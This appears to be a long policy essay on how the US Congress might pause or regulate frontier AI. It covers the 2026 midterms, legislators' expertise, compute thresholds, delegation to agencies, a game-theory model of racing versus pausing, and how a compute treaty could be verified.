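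None of these measures concerned the training of AI models. Five were full bans on data centres, twelve were partial bans, and three towns or cities in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several applied only above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts.

The reasons people give for opposing data centres do not fully support either Krueger or Landes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% of respondents cited the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. Local harms clearly came first, but more people cited distrust of AI or its industry than utility costs.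 CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* adds that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it helped society were more open to one.

In an NBC exit poll often cited as proof of a mandate on AI, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, but reports disagree about what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Lau and colleagues say it was about AI and data centres. If the pollsters asked about both at once, nobody can separate concern about AI from concern about data centres in the answers. Voters were also more concerned about the economy, high petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

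Krueger's examples of winning candidates are mostly people who opposed data centres, such as Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building them and unseated the governor of Texas. A few examples support his case better, such as William Lawrence, a newly elected congressman from Michigan who, according to Crowell & Moring, called for a pause on AI development as well as opposing local data centres. The election gives Congress good reason to regulate data centres and some encouragement to regulate AI. The polls Krueger cites are stronger evidence for a pause, including one in which 70% of Democrats supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts.

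### What people think after studying AI

Probably few of the people who answered these polls had spent even a weekend learning about AI. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls could show whether their views would last after they learned more, but those held so far have mostly covered other questions.

In early 2024, the Belgian government, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, brought together 60 people chosen by lot. They spent three weekends discussing how Europe should handle AI and presented recommendations to the government. Negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the EU AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not have changed it much.

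In late 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise with Meta, in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Participants tended to become more favourable to AI as they learned about it, according to results the lab published in April 2024. This is a reason to doubt that an informed public would want a pause. But Meta commissioned the exercise, and participants discussed matters such as what chatbots should remember about their users, not whether companies should build superintelligence.

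Taiwan's experience is more encouraging for people who want deliberation to lead to law. In March 2024, its digital ministry invited about 450 randomly selected citizens to an online discussion of how to protect the public from false information, including scams that used AI to imitate famous people. The participants strongly supported making large platforms responsible for the adverts they carried. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to verify advertisers. The government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so the discussion probably did not cause the law by itself. The subject was also much narrower than the future of AI.

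No national legislature appears to have asked a citizens' assembly whether to pause frontier AI. Ireland has shown how to connect such a body to a real decision. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and a parliamentary committee then had to consider its recommendations. Voters changed the constitution in May 2018, and a new law followed that December. The whole process took just over two years, which is too long to delay a first AI law.

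Congress could avoid most of the delay by running an assembly alongside its own hearings. If it started one in January 2027, it could have recommendations by summer, before a bill moving at the speed of California's SB 53 would reach the president. The members would be most useful on questions of values, such as how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for faster medical progress, and less useful on technical questions, such as how many operations a compute threshold should allow.

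### Laws that Congress passed in a hurry

On 13 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told NBC that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The House had one working week left before it recessed until after the midterms, so Congress was unlikely to act quickly.

Congress has legislated quickly in other emergencies. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September and three days after the final bill was introduced. The act greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Congress could act so quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of these powers for years. Legislators uneasy about the speed ensured that 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005.

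The expiry date forced a new vote, but in March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. One of the other two let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency came to use it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed that provision several times before Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013. The leak led Congress to make its main correction, ending the bulk collection, in 2015, almost 14 years after the original act. The provision itself lapsed in 2020.

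The bank rescue of 2008 was faster. On 20 September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, with a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing its decisions. The House voted the first bill down on 29 September. Bush signed a much longer version on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request. By then, Congress had added court review, an oversight panel and a special inspector general, as well as unrelated items such as a tax exemption for children's wooden arrows.

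Within two weeks, the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks instead of their bad mortgage assets, which the act's broad wording allowed. Congress later cut the limit to $475 billion, and the power to make new commitments ended in October 2010, the latest date the act permitted. This expiry date worked better than the ones in the Patriot Act. By then the crisis had eased, and the inspector general and the oversight panel had published regular reports on where the money went, so legislators knew much more about the program they were ending.

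Johnson has a point if he means that rushed laws contain mistakes and give officials more power than legislators realise. But Congress can pass a major law within weeks if members are frightened enough and somebody has a draft ready. A pause with an end date is easier to correct than most emergency laws, since it ends if Congress does nothing. A hurried charter could also have an expiry date, but the Patriot Act suggests that the date will do little good unless officials also have to report publicly on how they use their powers.

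### Who is paying to shape the outcome?

AI companies, executives and investors have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger rules.

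Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that a Republican senator from South Carolina lost after receiving $4.5 million in AI money, among the largest amounts of the cycle, and that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "boosters" of AI. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans in general lean towards building data centres, and a bad year for the party would defeat boosters anyway.

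Money may matter more in less prominent contests. Bores, one of the industry's top targets, lost his race for Congress. Campaigners for a pause have much less to spend. Irreplaceable's new campaign has a seven-figure budget, AP reports, so it has at most a tenth of what Leading the Future started with. Advocates also pay for polls, as Bores's organisation did, and can choose questions that suit them.

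Companies will probably have their greatest advantage after a law has passed, when an agency asks for comments on technical rules and few voters are watching. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). More than half of the comments came from business interests, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction those commenters wanted. If Congress leaves most of an AI charter to agency rules, it could reduce this advantage by setting minimum requirements in the act and paying independent experts to comment.

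## Do legislators understand AI well enough to write the law?

House Speaker Mike Johnson wants AI companies rather than Congress to take the lead on safety. He told CNN in September 2026 that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never legislate on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* quotes Lieu, who has a computer science degree, arguing that members don't need one to see why companies should be able to turn off a rogue model.

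A legislature writing an AI law chooses the aims and how much risk to accept, defines what the law covers, and sets the technical tests. Only the definitions and tests need technical skill. An engineer may be better than a senator at estimating the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but has no better claim to decide whether faster medical research is worth that chance. Developers also have a financial stake in that decision. Johnson himself complained that the companies had "no consensus among them" on guardrails, so somebody would still have to choose between their proposals.

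State governors may be dividing the work in this way. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) quotes a social media post claiming that four governors admitted that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. According to another post in the article, the same governors' council wants independent evaluations or audits of frontier models. These posts are weak evidence of what the governors said, but the two positions are consistent, since someone who cannot judge a model has good reason to want an outside expert to do it.

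### Engineers, lawyers and newcomers

Few members of Congress have technical training. *Membership of the 119th Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists 10 engineers, two physicists, two chemists and five software company executives among 541 members, including non-voting delegates. That is at most 19 people, or 3.5%, while 187 have law degrees. *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (U.S. House of Representatives Library, 2025) counts engineers by degree instead of career and names at least 12 in the House, where the Congressional Research Service found nine. Neither count measures knowledge of AI, since most engineers have never trained a model.

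The members who draft AI bills know much more about AI than the average member. Jay Obernolte, for example, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Most of his colleagues will rely on party leaders, committee chairs and staff when they vote, as they do on tax or farming.

An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) argues that legislators cover too many subjects to specialise in one as demanding as AI. It cites a 2018 hearing where Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. The point about time is good, but the anecdote is poor evidence, because Hatch was a lawyer and may have wanted a familiar answer on the record.

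Many members are also new. When the present Congress began in January 2025, 135 members of the House, about 31%, had served there for two years or less, and November's election will bring dozens more newcomers. Each House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject and deal with constituents. Legislative aides commonly leave a post within about three years. In a 2017 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises members' offices, 83% thought it very important for staff to have the knowledge and skills to support members, but only 15% were very satisfied that they did.

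Surveys of state legislators are of limited help. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators, most of whom used AI in their work. A legislator can learn something about what AI can do by using a chatbot, but very little about how to test it for dangerous abilities.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, and 129 offices responded (about 2%). The respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and the survey ended before ChatGPT appeared. In their case studies, which are more useful here, the researchers found that early state laws on AI attracted support from both parties partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts.

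A sponsor's training may matter less than the expert help available. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, is a lawyer, but he had a report from the California governor's expert group to work from. Though Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, is a computer scientist, New York's governor then insisted on bringing his bill closer to SB 53.

### Where Congress gets its advice

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and presented options instead of recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports, and by the time it closed it cost around $22 million a year.

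Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, and they began with Congress itself. Critics called the office slow and thought other organisations could do its work. Some Republicans also resented its 1980s reports casting doubt on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995. The 1972 act is still law, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it again.

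The complaint about speed would be more serious now. A full study often took 18 months or longer. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month study.

Other bodies have taken over parts of the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team now has more than 100 staff and publishes two-page briefings and long assessments. The Congressional Research Service employs about 600 people across all subjects and answers members' questions in confidence, but it does not recommend policies.

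Congressional offices also take on scientists as fellows, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship programme since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. Outside organisations often pay the fellows, which saves Congress money but gives the funders some influence over which experts members hear from. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding some AI fellows through another organisation, while companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping pay for others.

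Britain's Parliament has had its own science office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. The office is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. These suit busy legislators better than a study that takes two years. Yet Britain still has no law on frontier AI, so good briefings are evidently not enough to produce one.

Congress has had usable advice too. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu published a report with 89 recommendations on AI. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that party leaders greeted this and later efforts "with a shrug." Congress's inaction probably has more to do with its leaders' priorities than with ignorance.

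### Does a pause need less understanding?

A pause can be easier to write than a charter because it can leave out the technical tests. A bill that stopped all training above a threshold until a fixed date would need little more than a definition, a date and a penalty. A charter like the FRONTIER Act also has to specify who may evaluate models, what counts as catastrophic harm and which incidents companies must report.

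However, a badly drawn definition does more damage in a pause than in a reporting law. If Congress set the threshold too low in a reporting law, some harmless developers would fill in unnecessary forms, but the same mistake in a pause would stop their work. A legislator can write a pause with less technical knowledge, but has to be more confident that the definition is right.

Most proposed pauses also raise the difficult questions again when they end. Sanders and Casar would keep their pause until a new agency, advised by a board of AI experts, had model review processes in place. The agency would have to devise the tests that Congress had left out. Only a pause with a fixed end date avoids this work, because development can resume whether or not the tests exist.

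Legislators need very little technical knowledge to write some parts of a charter. Lieu's requirement that companies be able to turn off their models is an example. Engineers would have to work out how to comply, but a legislator can understand the purpose and decide whether the duty is worth the expense.

### Counting operations

Sanders and Casar's threshold of 10^25 operations looks precise, and for many language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate whether training crossed it. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

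Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters (671 billion) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so the rule doesn't cover it.

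| Model | Released | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | About 5 × 10^24 | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the totals for their newest models. GPT-6 Astra and the strongest Claude and Gemini models almost certainly exceed the threshold, since GPT-4 probably passed it by 2023.

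The threshold becomes less accurate with time. A growing number of ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper, and better training methods let increasingly capable models stay below it. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained just under the limit could in two years match one that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today, and in three years one that takes 2.7 × 10^26. To keep covering the same level of ability, Congress would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years.

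A drafter also has to decide which operations count toward the training total. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's skill with less computation. If the law ignored the computation behind those answers, it might not cover the small model. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more time to work on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

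Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that compute thresholds are arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than risk. They are right, but officials can apply a threshold before a model exists, so it is a reasonable way to choose which projects to examine, though a much poorer basis for prison sentences.

### Which humans, and at what?

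Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September defines superintelligence as any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A court would have to decide which humans to use for comparison, how many tasks make a broad range and what counts as an easy modification.

An AI model's ranking against humans can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass. Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that many people in the comparison group had failed the exam before. He estimated that the same answers would rank at about the 48th percentile among only those who passed.

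Today's leading models plausibly meet the summary's definition if "human" means an average adult, since they can write software, translate, and answer legal and medical questions better than most people. The case is much weaker if "human" means an expert in each field. METR's estimate that an early Claude Mythos could complete 16-hour tasks half the time doesn't settle the question. Some readers would see a match for a skilled professional, while others would object that an employee who failed half the time would probably lose the job.

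The phrase "can easily be modified" widens the definition further. If connecting an existing model to new tools, or training it a little more, would let it do many more jobs, its developer could possess a forbidden system before making the change. The drafters need some such phrase, because otherwise a company could avoid the ban by leaving out one small component. But they could limit it by setting a maximum cost or amount of extra training for the modification.

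The summary also covers AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." Many things could undermine a government, such as a successful hack of a federal agency. A judge would probably read "undermining" narrowly because the summary uses it as an example of something as extreme as disempowering humanity.

The bill as introduced is narrower, since it covers only systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, but it still doesn't specify which humans to compare them with. Judges can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, which is a real risk when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. Congress could reduce that risk by having the new department publish the tests and human comparison groups, and by applying criminal penalties only after the department has notified a developer that its system is covered.

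Conflicting state definitions would add to the confusion. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, worries that each state could define AI products differently. A single federal definition would prevent that, but if it were bad, it would apply in every state.

### A law that ChatGPT overtook

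The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act classified systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. Officials had begun discussing the gap before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A week after the release, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that still left most duties for general-purpose systems to a later measure.

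In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of "foundation models," its name for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, preferring codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed in December on some duties for all general-purpose models and more for those trained with over 10^25 operations. More experts on the original drafting team might have helped a little, but few experts in 2021 expected a chatbot to reach the public so quickly.

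Very few models had passed 10^25 operations when the negotiators chose that figure as the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The negotiators had allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without new legislation and apply the stricter duties to an equally capable model below it. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it does not pose the same risks.

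American rules have aged quickly too. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland admits in CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* that parts of his own 2024 executive order on AI are "antiquated now." A federal statute would be harder to update than an order like his, because Congress would have to vote again.

### Leaving the details to an agency

Legislatures usually solve this problem by choosing the aims and having an agency write the technical requirements. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, Congress required limits on common air pollutants that would protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety." The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the figures and revises them as the science improves, so members of Congress do not need to know how much ozone damages the lungs.

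Congress has also delegated technical decisions about a technology it barely understood. When it passed the Radio Act of 1927, broadcasting was only a few years old. The Act created a commission to license stations according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity" and let it assign frequencies and power levels.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends that Britain keep most technical details out of its planned AI law. These include thresholds, evaluation metrics, evaluators' access to models, and the format of companies' reports. The authorities would settle them later, with advice from the AI Safety Institute. The institute would remain a technical body rather than a regulator. The paper warns that companies might stop trusting the institute if it could also punish them.

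Some American companies want a similar division. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (Colorado Politics, 2026), an opinion piece from the industry group TechNet, argues that Congress cannot write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with frontier AI, so it should set lasting principles and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the tests. TechNet's members would have many chances to influence those tests, but the argument about speed is still correct.

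In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. As developers improved, the center would raise the standard without waiting for Congress.

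The proposal gives companies a reason to compete on safety, but the best practice may still not be good enough. If no developer could reliably control its most advanced model, the developer with the least bad model would set the standard and gain legal protection. Liccardo also doubts that current tests are reliable, yet the center would need good tests to identify the safest models. Congress could partly fix these problems by also requiring a minimum level of safety.

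### What judges would allow

Delegation has become riskier in the United States. Under a rule from the 1984 *Chevron* case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

Suppose Congress regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department counts the computation used in distillation toward that limit. A developer sues because the statute mentions only "training." Under *Chevron*, the department would probably have won if its reading was reasonable. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, a judge who preferred the developer's reading could exempt the model, even if the department understood the technology far better.

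Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly giving the department power to define how developers count operations. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that a statute can grant such discretion. Judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. They also still tend to defer to agencies on technical facts, such as whether a test revealed a dangerous ability. Granting this power requires careful drafting, which Congress's many lawyers are well equipped to do.

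Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the EPA could not use a seldom-invoked section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

A charter with only a general instruction to "ensure the safety of frontier models" would probably not let an agency stop all frontier training in the country. If Congress wants the agency to be able to order a pause later, it needs to grant that power in plain words and specify when the agency may use it. Drafters cannot rely on a vague safety clause to avoid a difficult vote about a pause.

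### The experts an agency would need

An agency also has to hire people who can write and enforce the rules. Most federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay leading researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher salaries, as it has for some financial regulators. But some of the people best qualified to examine frontier models would still come from the companies that build them, and might hope to return.

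Funding research does not by itself produce capable regulators. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that Britain had allocated £400 million to its AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. Those regulators would have to apply much of what the institute learned.

Even a well-staffed agency would depend on companies for information about unreleased models, training methods and failed safety tests. A company that disliked a proposed threshold could point to harmless models the threshold would cover and not mention dangerous ones it would miss. Congress can reduce this dependence by giving the agency power to inspect models and internal records, including training logs that legislators may not be able to interpret themselves, and by protecting employees who report problems.

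## What if other countries do neither?

Congress could send inspectors to read OpenAI's training logs, but not Alibaba's. Many opponents of a pause think this settles the question. They argue that if the United States stopped and China carried on, America would lose its lead and somebody less careful would build the same technology anyway. The same objection applies to a charter wherever it slows development.

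### What a lone pause would cost

Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another country to catch up within a couple of years. Supporters and opponents of a halt therefore largely agree that one country cannot hold back advanced AI for long.

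A short lead still matters at the current pace. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every four months, a developer six to 12 months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 2.8 to 8 times as long as its rivals' models can. A six-week pause would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and a year's pause all of it.

If American progress stopped, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American research and can train their models on the answers of American ones. Nobody knows by how much. In September, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices," Scripps News reports. He is right, but the US government can make only some of those choices.

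### Rules on selling and limits on building

Rules on selling AI in a country apply to foreign companies as well as domestic ones. The EU AI Act, for example, covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. An American charter could require DeepSeek to pass the same tests as OpenAI before selling to Americans. American companies would then be at no disadvantage at home, though they might still lose customers in countries without such tests.

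Sales rules have gaps. A company can stay out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new Llama model from the EU. If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, Americans can download the model whether or not it has passed any test. And a foreign government that wants a model for its own hackers doesn't need to sell it.

Limits on development bind only the companies a government can reach. Congress can regulate training in the United States and by American companies abroad, and it can reach somewhat further by controlling chips. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced processors in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But this influence will shrink as China makes better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few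 of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own, though he thinks they are probably many years behind.

How much of its lead a country loses under a charter depends on the charter's duties. Reporting accidents takes some staff time but hardly delays a model. Strict security may even protect the lead, since a rival that stole a model's weights would catch up immediately. A waiting period causes more delay. If the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes delayed each new model by that long, and Chinese companies did not wait, a lead of six to 12 months would disappear after two to six generations of models. The lead would last longer if other work continued during the wait.

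### When would a state choose to stop?

Critics usually assume that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show that this need not be true. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The mathematics is easy to check, so the argument depends mostly on whether the assumptions are realistic.

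In their model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. The probability of losing control is zero for a winner that paused and *r* for one that raced. The authors set *r* at 15%, based on expert surveys.

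The state with the larger capability lead is more likely to win, but racing against a rival that has paused also raises a state's odds of winning by a factor of *e*^*B*, where *B* = *r*/*σ* and *σ* measures technological uncertainty. The more uncertain the technology, the less a state gains from the extra speed.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

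*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − *e*^−*B*)*q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still the better choice when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(*e*^*B* − 1)*q* − 1.

Suppose the states are equally capable, so *q* is 0.5, and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. With *r* at 0.15 and *σ* at 0.1, *B* is 1.5. The first threshold is then 1.59, so a state should join a pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good, with both measured relative to a safe loss. The second threshold is 8.86, so a state should pause alone only if it thinks losing control would be at least 8.86 times as bad.

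The table gives one state's average payoff when *C* is 4, which lies between the two thresholds.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

In the situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust," each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, though both would rather pause together than race together. Below 1.59, both states race, and above 8.86, both pause without an agreement.

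A lone pause does badly because it prevents little danger. The racing state would win about 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to about 12%, while the pausing state's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%.

The thresholds move a good deal when the inputs change. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Case | Pause if rival pauses | Pause even if rival races |
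|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, as above | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| State ahead, with a 73% chance of winning | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| State behind, with a 27% chance of winning | 2.79 | 13.42 |

The country that is behind is harder to persuade to stop, because it could overtake by racing. If America is ahead, China might need more reassurance than America before agreeing.

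### The assumptions that matter

The most important assumption is that pausing makes superintelligence completely safe and that somebody still builds it. The "pause" in this model therefore resembles slow, careful development more than a treaty that stops the work. The result doesn't depend on perfect safety, since a 5% risk under a pause would raise the first threshold only to about 2.0. But if a treaty kept both states from finishing, neither would get the prize, and the value each state placed on the present balance of power would have to replace the 0.50 in the table.

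Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states put the same value on *C*. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that people now take the danger more seriously. This evidence is mostly Western, and few of the people behind it make decisions about war or trade. Trump recently called the technology "almost completely good," according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who believes that may put *C* well below either threshold.

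Each state also chooses only once in the model, whereas a real government could resume work if it caught its rival cheating, which would make joining a pause less risky. The model also has no middle option between racing and pausing, though the paper suggests adding one in which states continue development with greater attention to safety. A charter would be such an option, and the paper expects this kind of option to be rational in some circumstances.

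### How inspectors would police a joint pause

If the two countries are in the "Trust" position, each needs good evidence that the other has stopped. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would first form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

The treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

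An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, each running at half that speed, would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one. A small group of hidden chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would be of little use for frontier training. A hundred such groups could reach the upper limit in about two weeks if they ran together efficiently, and the chips would cost around $50 million. Slow connections between sites make that difficult, but developers are getting better at training across several locations.

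Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would need constant physical access to monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

The treaty would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and inspectors would enforce the restrictions partly by interviewing researchers. Governments could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, delay useful AI and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. They don't think there is enough political will for it yet.

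Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a similar system called a "Compute Pause Button." They cite earlier proposals to limit a training run to a total of 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and to limit a group of chips to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. At that speed, the chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A limit on speed lets inspectors identify a suspicious data centre before anyone trains a model there.

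Their system would put some of the controls in the hardware. A chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or might connect at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips. An expert panel would lower the limits as training methods improved, using tests of how capable a model could become with a given amount of training computation. The authors admit that some of the hardware controls are not ready. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, so the two proposals are not independent evidence that verification would work.

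### Could a country cheat?

Inspectors can probably find a very large data centre, because it needs a lot of power and cooling. They would have more trouble telling what the chips inside are doing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. An inspector might need to examine the software closely to tell training from customer use, and the owner would object that this exposed trade or military secrets.

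Research is even harder to police. A few people can develop a better training method on a small number of chips, and a government that wanted to hide their work could tell them what to say when inspectors interviewed them. If such methods became efficient enough, inspectors would have to search for much smaller groups of chips. Hardware controls would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless governments found and replaced them.

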